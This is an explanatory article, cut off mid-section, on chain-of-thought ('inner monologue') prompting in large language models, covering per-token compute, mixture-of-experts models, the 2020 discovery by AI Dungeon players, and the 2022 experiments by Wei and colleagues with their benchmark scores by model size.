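# Inner monologue and chain-of-thought prompting in large dense language models

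## Language models, dense networks and intermediate text

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. The user changes only the prompt, adding either a few solved examples that show their steps or an instruction such as "let's think step by step". Large models then solve many arithmetic and other multi-step problems that they fail when they answer immediately.

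Users of GPT-3, which OpenAI unveiled in 2020, discovered the effect of chain-of-thought prompting in July of that year, according to *NN Inner Monologue*, a reference page on the essayist Gwern's website. The effect was informally called "inner monologue". Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured it at Google, gave it its present name and reported in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that it appeared only in models of about 100 billion parameters. Both the effect and the claim about size depend on how these models turn text into more text.

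### Tokens and the forward pass

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed list. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a list of 50,257 tokens. Long numbers do not always split digit by digit, so Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, put spaces between the digits when they tested models on sums.

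The model only predicts the next token. It takes in all the text so far and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A simple rule then picks one (Wei and colleagues took the most probable each time), the program appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) writes this as the series $p(w_1)$, $p(w_2|w_1)$, $p(w_3|w_1,w_2)$ and so on, with each word conditional on all the earlier ones. The transformer, the network design behind every model discussed here, has worked this way since *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced it. The prediction is the same whether the user typed the earlier words or the model produced them.

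One run of the network, from the input to a prediction of one next token, is a forward pass. The text goes through a fixed stack of layers, and in each layer the network multiplies and adds using its parameters, the numbers it acquired in training. GPT-3 has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters. Each parameter accounts for about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a network with $N$ parameters needs roughly $2N$ floating-point operations (FLOP) for each token. Kaplan and colleagues add a second term for the work of looking back over earlier text:

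$$C_{\text{forward}} \approx 2N + 2\,n_{\text{layer}}\,n_{\text{ctx}}\,d_{\text{model}}$$

Here $n_{\text{layer}}$ is the number of layers, $n_{\text{ctx}}$ the number of tokens in the text, and $d_{\text{model}}$ the width of the network, meaning how many numbers represent each token inside it. For GPT-3 the first term is 350 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, gives a width of 12,288 and a maximum text length of 2,048 tokens, so the second term is under 5 billion. GPT-3 therefore uses nearly the same amount of computation for every token. The small part that varies depends on the length of the text, not on the difficulty of the question.

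Training takes more compute because it also involves calculating how to adjust each parameter. The usual estimate is $6N$ FLOP per token. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, and Brown and colleagues put the total at $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. This one-off total is called training compute. *CWM* (2025), a report on a more recent code model, derives $2N$ and $6N$ in the same way.

Nye and colleagues at MIT and Google attributed part of language models' trouble with multi-step arithmetic to this fixed budget. A model has a set number of layers and a set amount of computation, so it cannot do more work on a harder problem before it produces an output. Theorists have since formalized versions of this limit. The model can, however, produce more tokens. An answer of forty tokens takes forty forward passes, and each pass takes the text produced by the earlier ones as input.

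### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

The figure of $2N$ assumes that the model uses every parameter to process every token, as dense models do. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), GPT-3 was the largest known dense language model when OpenAI unveiled it, at over 100 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. This design replaces the feed-forward block, one of the main components of a layer, with several parallel blocks called experts and a small router. The router scores all the experts for each token and selects the few with the highest scores (*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, 2026). Only those experts run, and the layer outputs a weighted sum of their results. In *GLaM*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2021) describe a Google model whose router chose 2 of 64 experts for each token. GLaM had 1.2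 trillion parameters, about seven times as many as GPT-3, but only 96.6 billion were active for any one token. Processing a token took 180 billion FLOP, about half of GPT-3's 350 billion.

The gap can be far wider than that. In the table below, the first three rows come from Du and colleagues, the Mixtral row from *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), and the last two from *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026).

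| Model | Type | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | dense | 175 billion | 175 billion |
| GLaM | mixture-of-experts | 1.2 trillion | 96.6 billion |
| Switch-C | mixture-of-experts | 1.5 trillion | 1.5 billion |
| Mixtral-8x7B | mixture-of-experts | 47 billion | about 13 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | mixture-of-experts | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion |
| GPT-OSS-20B | mixture-of-experts | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion |

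Comparing dense and mixture-of-experts models by active parameters alone has some support for reasoning tasks. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained families of small models with between 8 and 256 experts per layer. Adding experts kept improving results on trivia questions. On GSM8K, a 2021 benchmark of grade-school math word problems, adding experts while holding active parameters fixed helped up to a point and then could hurt, even though the models kept getting better at predicting text. Among models that predicted text equally well, those with more active computation reasoned better. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, found a similar pattern on reading comprehension. They also found that chain-of-thought prompting helped mixture-of-experts models more than dense models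 of similar active size, as one would expect if written steps make up for limited computation per token. Both sets of experiments were small by current standards, and Abnar and colleagues warn that scale may have affected their results on such tasks.

But the active parameter count does not work as a common measure for dense and mixture-of-experts models either. In *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) matched total parameters, training compute and data, and a well-chosen mixture-of-experts model still beat the dense one while using fewer parameters for each token. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) also notes that equal active counts do not mean equal FLOP across the two designs. Its own active count includes all of the tables that convert tokens to and from numbers.

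The 100-billion-parameter threshold of 2022 came from dense models, but Nakamura and colleagues call mixture-of-experts a de facto standard among flagship models, naming Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, activates 49 billion parameters per token, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). There is no agreed way to decide whether it falls above or below the dense-model threshold.

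### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Two copies of the same network can behave very differently if they are trained differently. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it continues whatever document it is given and may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. The GPT-3 of 2020 was a base model, since Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune it (train it further on a particular task).

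An instruction-tuned model is trained further, often with human feedback on its answers, to respond to requests. InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned version of GPT-3, is an early example, and it causes some confusion in the literature. Wei and colleagues list "GPT-3" among the models they tested but add that the versions they used were presumably InstructGPT models, so their GPT-3 results probably don't describe a base model.

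A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The training usually uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they score well, for instance by reaching a correct final answer. Examples include DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, which Abnar and colleagues describe as adding computation without adding parameters, by generating more tokens. Reasoning models write their steps unprompted, whereas GPT-3 users had to elicit the steps through prompting.

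### Few-shot prompting

The main tool for doing so was few-shot prompting. The user puts several solved examples of a task into the prompt and ends with an unsolved case, so that the most probable continuation is a solution in the same form. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token context window. They called prompting with a single example one-shot, and prompting with only an instruction zero-shot. None of these settings changes the model's parameters. The examples affect the output only through the forward passes that process them, and the next prompt starts from the same network.

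In standard prompting, each example pairs a question with its answer. Chain-of-thought prompting differs only in adding the intermediate reasoning steps between the two.

### The cafeteria problem

Wei and colleagues open their paper by posing the same question with standard prompting and with chain-of-thought prompting: if a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, how many does it have? The right answer is 9.

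In standard prompting, the model first reads a solved example about a man called Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The example's answer is just "The answer is 11." The model then reads the cafeteria question and the marker that opens an answer. It continues the pattern and writes "The answer is". The next token has to be the number, so the network has to do both the subtraction and the addition before producing it, with no intermediate steps written down. The model writes 27. No way of adding or subtracting 23, 20 and 6 gives 27, and the output doesn't show how the model got it.

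For the second run, Wei and colleagues changed only the Roger example. In its answer, they wrote that Roger started with 5 balls, that 2 cans of 3 make 6, and that 5 + 6 = 11, then ended with the same sentence as before. Given the same cafeteria question, the model now continues as follows.

| Latest text the model has to go on | What it writes next | What that step takes |
|---|---|---|
| the cafeteria question | the cafeteria had 23 apples originally | repeating a number from the question |
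| the starting figure | 20 of them went on lunch | repeating a number from the question |
| both figures, in its own words | "23 - 20 = 3" | one subtraction |
| the result, 3 | the cafeteria bought 6 more, so "3 + 6 = 9" | one addition |
| the result, 9 | "The answer is 9." | repeating its own result |

The model wrote the 3, which does not appear in the question, and every later forward pass takes it as input just as it does the 6 that came from the user. If the model had written 4 instead, the later passes would have used the 4, and the answer would probably have been 10.

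The second answer also takes more computation. If each word, number and sign counts as one token, the standard answer has 5 tokens and the longer one has 43. A network of GPT-3's size needs about 1.75 trillion FLOP to generate the standard answer and 15 trillion to generate the longer one. These counts do not show whether the additional computation or the content of the steps explains the difference between the answers. The right-hand column of the table describes the written arithmetic, which anyone can check, not what happens inside the network.

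### Why one behaviour has two names

"Inner monologue" and "chain of thought" both refer to the kind of text in the middle column. *NN Inner Monologue* takes its name from an analogy with the human inner monologue, and treats "scratchpad" (Nye and colleagues' term) and "chain-of-thought" as names that academic groups gave the same thing when they rediscovered it. Wei and colleagues considered calling the text a solution or an explanation, but chose "chain of thought" because the text mimics a step-by-step thought process and because explanations usually come after an answer.

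Some writers distinguish the two terms. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, holds that a scratchpad stores earlier results for later steps to reuse, whereas a chain of thought only lists values one after another. That distinction is hard to maintain because the chain of thought in the cafeteria problem also reuses an earlier result, the 3, in a later step. The clearer differences are that Nye and colleagues prescribed a fixed layout for the scratchpad and, in most of their experiments, trained models to produce it.

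The steps in an inner monologue or chain of thought are part of the model's output, although both names suggest something private. The model produces them from the same list of tokens as the answer, by the same procedure, and Wei and colleagues describe their method as augmenting the outputs of a language model. A company can hide the steps from its customers, but the model has still written them. The numbers that pass through the network's layers are internal. *NN Inner Monologue* observes that models such as GPT-3 have no recurrent state, meaning a memory carried from one pass to the next, and so have to reuse their own output as working memory. The software saves the internal numbers for earlier tokens to avoid repeating work, but it could recompute them from the text.

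Wei and colleagues left open whether a network that writes intermediate steps is "actually 'reasoning'". The steps may not match the computation that produced the answer, and researchers call the degree of match faithfulness.

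## How users and researchers discovered the behaviour, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 and opened a test version to selected users in June. For everyone else, the easiest way to reach the model was AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which the player types what a character says or does and a language model writes what happens next. By July, paying players could switch to a version called Dragon, which ran on GPT-3. Players could also write their own opening scene, and some used this to talk to GPT-3 about subjects unrelated to adventures. Marginal Revolution's *GPT-3, etc* (2020), a reader's email posted on the economics blog that month, relays one player's claims that Dragon had written code and poetry, taught pharmacology and translated between English, French and Chinese.

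### Arithmetic by dialogue

Arithmetic was a natural thing to try because GPT-3 was inconsistent at it. Brown and colleagues had found that, with solved examples in the prompt, the model got every two-digit addition right but only 29% of two-digit multiplications and 9% of five-digit additions. Lacker asked the model direct questions in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020) and also found it imperfect at simple math.

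According to *NN Inner Monologue*, players discovered that they could get Dragon to solve multiplications and similar problems by setting up a fictional dialogue in which they coaxed a character in the game through the problem one step at a time. Dragon failed these problems when players simply asked for the answer.

Some of the earliest traces are on 4chan, an anonymous message board with a section for video games. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a list of links on Gwern's website, has three 4chan entries from 2020. In one, players talk to Holo, a wolf deity from a Japanese series of novels. Another is a screenshot of arithmetic worked out in a scene with Lilly, a character from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*. The directory gives only the year for these entries, but it dates two posts by a user called kleptid to 17 July 2020, so those posts are the best evidence of when the behaviour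 was discovered.

Using a fictional character did not always work. One player who wanted to teach the game to balance parentheses offered characters $1,000 to be his pupils, and tried describing them as mathematicians. The game usually produced a story in which the character correctly wrote the answer on a blackboard, but the text did not include the answer. Solved examples without steps were also unreliable. Another player gave the game three equations with their solutions and then asked for $x$ in four more. It solved $x + 2 = 5$ and $x^2 + x = 110$ correctly, but gave 4 for $2x + 6 = 10$ and 10 for $101 + 10x = 121$, when both answers are 2. That player was already using the game's "redo" button to discard bad replies.

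People with direct access to GPT-3 were finding related tricks. In a 2020 post listed in the directory, a user called blixt got GPT-3 to add its own "internal monologue" in parentheses and found that this helped. *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities* (2021), by AI Dungeon's maker, Latitude, describes a similar method for grading text, in which the model generates an intermediate step before the score.

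### Summing a list by recursion

The fullest first-hand record is *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020), a post by Robertson on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Robertson used AI Dungeon to get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers recursively, by taking the first number off the list, adding it to a running total and repeating the procedure on the rest. The post includes the failures along the way, which are as informative as the final result.

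Robertson began by asking the model how to do it. The model proposed two steps, but when Robertson asked about the first, it started from an empty list. When Robertson asked how to select an item from an empty list, the model replied that this was impossible and that the program would crash. Its next attempt described a loop with a running total, but the loop added the total to itself. After several more muddled exchanges, Robertson suggested taking the item at position zero and splitting it off, and the model answered "Exactly!" The plan that worked therefore came largely from Robertson's questions. One commenter on the post warned that, in general, the most impressive demonstrations would tend to be those where it is hardest to see how much work the human has put into the prompt. The commenter thought that only a little of this was going on here, which seems to understate Robertson's contribution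 to the planning.

The model's attempts to carry out the plan are better evidence. Given a list containing 7, 4 and 9, it gave 7 as the first item and 4 and 9 as the rest. For the next list, it wrote that it couldn't find the rest, then wrote a definition, repeated the question on its own and answered correctly. The model was less reliable at addition. It wrote that 0 plus 4 is 5 and got it right only after a correction. For 455 plus 38, it gave 483 instead of 493 and wrote that it had remembered to carry. It then got 278 plus 56 and 245 plus 76 right, carrying both times, but gave 1241 for 115 plus 23, which needs no carrying. Brown and colleagues had already reported that GPT-3's wrong sums often came from a failure to carry.

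For the final run, Robertson opened the game in two browser tabs. Robertson used one to split the list and the other to keep the total, and moved the results between them.

| List | First item | Rest of the list | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 3, 4, 5 | 9 | 3, 4, 5 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4, 5 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| 4, 5 | 4 | 5 | 12 + 4 = 16 |
| 5 | 5 | none | 16 + 5 = 21 |

The total is right, but the run took two re-rolls. AI Dungeon picks each token partly at random, so a player who dislikes a reply can discard it and draw another. This matters more for longer procedures. *NN Inner Monologue* gives a simple model in which each step succeeds with probability $P$, nobody corrects errors, and all $n$ steps therefore succeed with probability $P^n$. The table contains eleven small steps (four first items, three remainders and four sums). At 90% reliability per step, the whole run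 would succeed 31% of the time, and at 99% about 90% of the time. A player who repairs one or two steps without reporting it can therefore make an unreliable procedure look dependable. Robertson disclosed the re-rolls and used them only where the model had given no answer, so luck is a poor explanation for four correct sums. But the post has no attempt at the same list in a single step, and GPT-3 could do each sum in the table directly, so the post shows that GPT-3 completed a procedure in pieces but not that the pieces were necessary.

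Others had trouble repeating the experiment. A commenter with a paid account pasted in Robertson's opening question and got a reply recommending a function called recursive_sum(). Robertson thought the commenter had given up too soon and should have kept talking to the model. Turner (2020) noted in an August addition to *To what extent is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* that in the mode where players wrote their own openings, the game used the much smaller GPT-2 for the first reply. The commenter had used that mode and judged the model by the first reply, so the poor result may have come from GPT-2. Dragon was also not quite the GPT-3 described in OpenAI's paper, because the game's developers had trained it further on their own data, and players could not see either difference from within the game.

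Another commenter described a method that worked better. The user gives the model about four solved examples, asks a new question, regenerates the answer until it is good, and leaves that answer in the text. After about three rounds, the model did much better than it had with the original examples alone. This is few-shot prompting in which the model writes some of the examples. The successful transcripts therefore involve a good deal of human selection.

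### Rationales, verifiers and scratchpads

Researchers were training networks to write out steps before GPT-3 existed. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling and colleagues (2017) collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a rationale, a written explanation that leads to the answer. They trained a network to produce the rationale and then choose among five options. Standard networks trained on the same rationales scored about 20%, no better than guessing. Ling and colleagues' system, which also worked out a hidden program of arithmetic operations behind each rationale, reached 36%. The idea of putting the explanation before the answer is therefore at least three years older than the AI Dungeon threads, but in 2017 no general-purpose model could do this without special training.

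In February 2021, *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* by Reynolds and McDonell argued that solved examples often help GPT-3 locate a task it has already learned rather than teach it a new one, so a well-worded instruction may work as well. They also argued that the model should write out its reasoning before answering because a forward pass has a fixed amount of computation, a point Nye and colleagues later made too. They suggested opening the answer with "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps," but didn't measure its effect across a benchmark. Kojima and colleagues tested that sentence in 2022 alongside their own, now better known, "let's think step by step".

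Writing out steps did not always help in early tests. In March 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, and reported that letting their models write a solution before the answer lowered accuracy. A model that makes a mistake in one step has to build the rest of its solution on it.

The opposite result came in October 2021, when Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They trained versions of GPT-3 on the benchmark, which has 8,500 problems and worked solutions written by people. A 6-billion-parameter model trained to write the solution before the answer got 20.6% of the test problems right, compared with 5.2% for a model of the same size trained to give only the final answer. Unlike the AI Dungeon transcripts, this experiment compared networks of the same size on the same problems,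 with and without the steps. However, it tested the effect of training, and the AI Dungeon players had not trained a model.

Most of the paper is about a second model, the verifier, which Cobbe and colleagues trained to judge whether a solution was correct. They had the first model write 100 solutions to each problem and kept the one that the verifier scored highest. With this method, the largest system scored about 55%, while a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. The procedure resembles the player's re-roll button, except that a trained model chooses the solution, without access to the right answer.

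Nye and colleagues followed in November with the scratchpad. They used language models of 2 million to 137 billion parameters and, for addition, trained them on worked sums. For 29 + 57, the model first writes that 9 and 7 make 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2, 5 and the carried 1 make 8, and then the answer, 86. The training sums had up to eight digits. On sums of nine and ten digits, the larger models with scratchpads still did well, while models trained to give the sum directly did not. This suggests that the scratchpad models had learned a procedure they could extend, at least by a digit or two.

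They also tried evaluating polynomials, which means substituting a number for $x$ and working out each term.

| Polynomial evaluation, share correct | Direct answer | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt only | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| After training on the task | 31.8% | 50.7% |

In a third set of experiments, the models traced Python programs by writing down the value of each variable after each line, and again predicted the output better than models that predicted it directly. The paper's results relied mostly on training, and the polynomial scores show how much it added. But the gain in the upper row of the table came from prompting a model to show its steps, without any training, and was reported two months before Wei and colleagues published their results.

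### The dispute over priority

The question of who came first returned in April 2026, when The Atlantic published Reisner's *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*. Other sites retold the story, some with the wrong dates. Nolan's *4chan Users Discovered Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google Did* dates the players' discovery to 2022 and Google's paper to January 2024. Elsewhere, the Google paper is dated to 2023. The players made their discovery in July 2020, eighteen months before Wei and colleagues released the Google paper in January 2022. If the players had begun in 2022, they would have had no claim to be first.

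The correct dates give the players a good claim to having first found that a large language model, without training for the purpose, can solve a problem it otherwise fails if the user gets it to write out the steps. Ling and colleagues' model also wrote out steps, but it was trained to do so. Reynolds and McDonell published seven months after the first threads. The first rediscovery listed in *NN Inner Monologue* came from EleutherAI, a volunteer research group rather than an academic team.

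The claim that players "invented AI reasoning" goes much further. Today's commercial reasoning models depend on reinforcement learning, which no player did, and researchers were already training networks on written solutions in 2017. The players' evidence was also anecdotal. A transcript can show that something happened once, under conditions the player may not fully know, but it can't give a success rate, and people don't post failed sessions. Nobody in the threads could say whether the steps helped on most problems or a few, or whether a different model would have done the same.

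The 2022 papers addressed those questions. Wei and colleagues repeated their comparison of the two kinds of prompt across several families of models, which let them report an effect of model size. Kojima and colleagues did a similar comparison for a bare instruction. These comparisons were a substantial contribution that a message board was unlikely to make. Nolan complains that Google's paper did not mention 4chan. The complaint is fair as a matter of credit, since scholars ordinarily cite earlier observations as well as earlier measurements, but the surviving records contain no evidence that the Google team had seen the threads.

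### Why the discovery came after release

OpenAI's researchers had GPT-3 before anyone else and tested it on dozens of tasks, including arithmetic, but they published without reporting the effect of chain-of-thought prompting. As is normal in benchmark testing, they chose a prompt format, applied it to every question and scored the answers. On arithmetic, they prompted the model to give the result immediately. Models trained on ordinary text rarely write out their working unprompted, so the researchers could not tell from those answers what a different prompt would produce. The theory of the time did not help either, because Kaplan and colleagues could forecast how well a larger model would predict text, but not which problems it would solve or what prompt it would need.

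Players instead worked by trial and error, rephrasing prompts that failed, with the whole conversation in the model's context. There were many players, and the game's format led them towards characters who explain themselves. This took no expertise in machine learning, only access, which the public did not have until GPT-3 was released.

Gwern concluded from these experiences that "sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence". A prompt that reliably gets a model to solve a kind of problem shows that the model can solve it, but if a prompt fails, another may still work. Arithmetic was one of several cases in which a different prompt gave better results. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than a coin toss in Brown and colleagues' evaluation. A 2020 prompt by Brockman that set up a clarifying exchange between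 two agents reached 69% on the development questions, according to the title of its entry in the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*. Reynolds and McDonell found that a plain "French:" and "English:" layout with no examples gave better translations than the ten-example prompt in OpenAI's paper.

When a player re-rolls until the model gives the right answer, the player may be the one who knows it. A model that guesses at random on a question with five options will pick the right one at least once in five tries 67% of the time. A success is evidence of ability only if the reply is chosen without using the correct answer, or if the model keeps succeeding on new problems without help. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier meets this condition, but many of the 2020 transcripts don't.

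The negative half, that a low score does not prove a model lacks an ability, has held up better. GPT-3's 29% on two-digit multiplication accurately measured its performance with one kind of prompt, but it was a lower bound on what the model could do. People outside OpenAI raised that bound within two months of the paper without changing the model's parameters. Anyone who claims that a model lacks an ability, such as a dangerous one, has to report how hard they tried to elicit it. Even a long search can miss a prompt that some user will type in the first week of use.

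## The 2022 prompting experiments and the effect of model size

Wei and colleagues measured how often written steps help by giving each model the same questions with standard and with chain-of-thought prompting. The first version of their paper, from January 2022, covered only Google's LaMDA models. Later versions added Google's larger PaLM models, then OpenAI's GPT-3, and finally Google's open model UL2 and OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. The results below are from the final version, which covers models from 350 million to 540 billion parameters.

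### How the experiment worked

One of the authors wrote eight short word problems with worked solutions, on subjects such as trees in a grove, cars in a parking lot and shared chocolates. Each solution is a few sentences long and ends with "The answer is" and a number. Wei and colleagues did not tune the eight solutions for the tests, and they used the same set on four of their five math benchmarks. For the fifth, the multiple-choice algebra benchmark AQuA (Ling et al., 2017), they used four examples from its training problems.

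GSM8K, with 1,319 test questions, was the hardest of the five for models that answered directly. SVAMP varies the structure of simple word problems, ASDiv covers a wide range of problem types, and MAWPS has four parts that range from one-step to multi-step problems. The team also tested five sets of commonsense questions and two artificial puzzles.

The models used greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable next token, so nobody could re-roll a bad answer as the AI Dungeon players had done. For LaMDA, Wei and colleagues averaged the scores over five random orderings of the examples. The order made little difference, so they ran the other models with one ordering to save computation.

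### GSM8K scores by model size

The paper's appendix gives every model's score. The table lists the GSM8K scores in order of model size, except for Codex, whose size Wei and colleagues do not give.

| Model | Parameters | Standard prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2% | 0.5% | −1.7 |
| LaMDA | 422 million | 2.6% | 0.4% | −2.2 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4% | 0.5% | −1.9 |
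| LaMDA | 2 billion | 3.6% | 1.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% | −1.6 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1% | 4.4% | +0.3 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% | +31.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |
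| Codex | not given | 19.7% | 63.1% | +43.4 |

Chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 18% to 57%, passing the 55% that Cobbe and colleagues had reached by training GPT-3 on thousands of GSM8K problems and adding a verifier. PaLM's prompt contained eight worked examples, none from GSM8K.

All seven models with 8 billion parameters or fewer did worse when they wrote out steps. Some of the differences are tiny. A drop of 0.8 points is about 11 questions out of 1,319, and UL2's gain is about 4 questions. But all seven scores fell, and several fell by half or more. Wei and colleagues read the small models' output and found that the chains of thought were fluent but illogical. Many outputs repeated themselves or rambled without reaching an answer that could be scored.

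The small models were also bad at arithmetic. To see how much this mattered, Wei and colleagues used a program to recalculate every equation in a chain of thought and carry the corrected results into later equations. This raised UL2's score on MAWPS from 19.1% to 42.7%, so many of its chains on easy problems were correct except for the arithmetic. On GSM8K, the score rose only from 4.4% to 6.9%, because UL2 mostly failed to work out which calculations to do.

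The table has no model between 20 and 62 billion parameters, so the benefit could begin anywhere in that range. Size is also not the only influence. PaLM 62B and LaMDA 68B are nearly the same size, but PaLM 62B gained about eight times as much from the reasoning steps and scored twice as high as even LaMDA 137B.

### Which problems gained

The gains were concentrated in problems that take several steps. MAWPS illustrates this well because its subsets differ mainly in how many steps their problems take. SingleOp problems need one operation, such as adding 7 bottle caps to a box that holds 7, while MultiArith problems need more than one.

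| Model | One-step problems, standard | One-step problems, with steps | Multi-step problems, standard | Multi-step problems, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 41.8% | 46.6% | 4.2% | 15.8% |
| PaLM 62B | 87.9% | 85.6% | 7.3% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3 175B | 90.9% | 88.8% | 33.8% | 91.7% |
| PaLM 540B | 94.1% | 94.1% | 42.2% | 94.7% |

The large models already solved about nine in ten of the one-step problems, so they had little room to improve, and a one-step problem has no intermediate result to write down. On the multi-step problems, chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM 62B's score from 7% to 74%. It nearly quadrupled even PaLM 8B's score, although it had slightly lowered that model's score on GSM8K. The model size at which chain-of-thought prompting begins to help therefore depends on how hard the problems are.

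Results on commonsense questions were mixed. Chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM 540B's accuracy from 68.6% to 77.8% on StrategyQA, whose questions require combining several facts, such as whether a pear would sink in water. Its accuracy at judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible rose from 80.5% to 95.4%, compared with 84% for an unaided sports enthusiast. PaLM 540B gained less than two points on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and GPT-3 175B fell from 79.5% to 73.5% on the same test.

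In one of the two puzzles, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". The examples in the prompt demonstrate the whole procedure, and the model only has to repeat it with new names, but small models still failed. PaLM 540B was right almost every time when the examples showed the steps. Although those examples used only two-word names, it also got 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names right. Standard prompting failed on the longer names.

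The wording of the examples had a fairly small effect on GSM8K scores. Two more co-authors independently wrote solutions to the eight problems, and LaMDA 137B scored 15.5% and 17.6% with theirs, compared with 14.3% for the original set and 6.5% for direct answers. Three sets of solutions written by crowd workers gave between 12% and 13%. The wording mattered more on other tasks. In the second puzzle, the model tracks whether a coin is still heads up after several people flip it or leave it alone, and LaMDA's score ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on who wrote the steps. Wei and colleagues also tried to get models to reverse a list of five items. Two of the researchers could not write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that led to perfect performance.

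### Reading the errors

To check whether correct answers came from sound reasoning, Wei and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen GSM8K solutions in which LaMDA 137B had reached the right answer. Nearly all had correct logic and arithmetic. The paper reports two answers that were correct by chance in its main text, but only one in its appendix. In the appendix's example, a third of 36 penguins go swimming and another third go inside to eat, and the model has to find how many are left. It calculated 12 for each group and answered 12 without subtracting. Such lucky answers are rare on GSM8K because the answer can be any number. Wei and colleagues found them much more common on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

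They also read 50 wrong solutions and sorted them by what it would take to correct them.

| What was wrong | Share of the 50 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 8% | 3 × 25 × 8 worked out as 300 |
| A wrong number in an otherwise correct solution | 16% | hours per week multiplied by the hourly wage instead of by the weeks worked |
| One missing step | 22% | the length of the second recipe given as the total for both |
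| Larger faults | 54% | see below |

Almost all of the 27 solutions with larger faults involved a misunderstanding of the question. In one problem, Gretchen has 110 coins, with 30 more gold than silver. LaMDA subtracted 30 from 110 to get 80 silver coins and then 80 from 110 to get 30 gold ones, so its answer had more silver than gold. The correct answer is 70 gold coins. In 8 of the 27 solutions, the statements did not follow from one another or contradicted basic facts.

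The samples were small, and the people who read them knew what they hoped to find, but the two sets of results are consistent. When LaMDA reached the right number, it had usually written a valid solution, and in nearly half of the failures the solution needed only one repair to be valid. Neither finding establishes that the model relied on the steps it wrote. Wei and colleagues tested that separately with altered prompts, including one that put the steps after the answer and gave scores close to those of standard prompting.

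"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" examined the effect of model size by comparing 45 of PaLM 62B's errors with PaLM 540B's answers to the same problems. It classified 20 of the errors as misunderstandings, 18 as a missing step and 7 as something else, such as repetition or invented facts. The larger model fixed a substantial portion of each group. In one problem, Tracy cuts 4 feet of wire into 6-inch pieces. PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and got 24 pieces, while PaLM 540B converted the wire to 48 inches, divided by 6 and got 8. In another, four schools each send a boys' team and a girls' team of five players, with a coach for each team. Both models counted 40 players, but the smaller model counted only 4 coaches, while the larger one counted 8 and reached the correct total of 48 people.

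The scores alone show that PaLM 540B fixed at least 39% of PaLM 62B's errors on GSM8K, since the smaller model got 70.1% of the problems wrong and the larger one got 27 percentage points more right. Reading the errors also showed that the fixes were spread over different kinds of error, which suggests that the larger model did not simply gain one missing skill. Wei and colleagues proposed that several abilities improve together, including understanding the question, keeping track of symbols, staying on topic and doing arithmetic. They also noted that larger models usually receive more training compute, so comparing two sizes cannot separate the effect of size from that of compute.

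### "Let's think step by step"

Wei and colleagues gave every model examples. In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, reported that one sentence could replace them. Their method takes two calls to the model:

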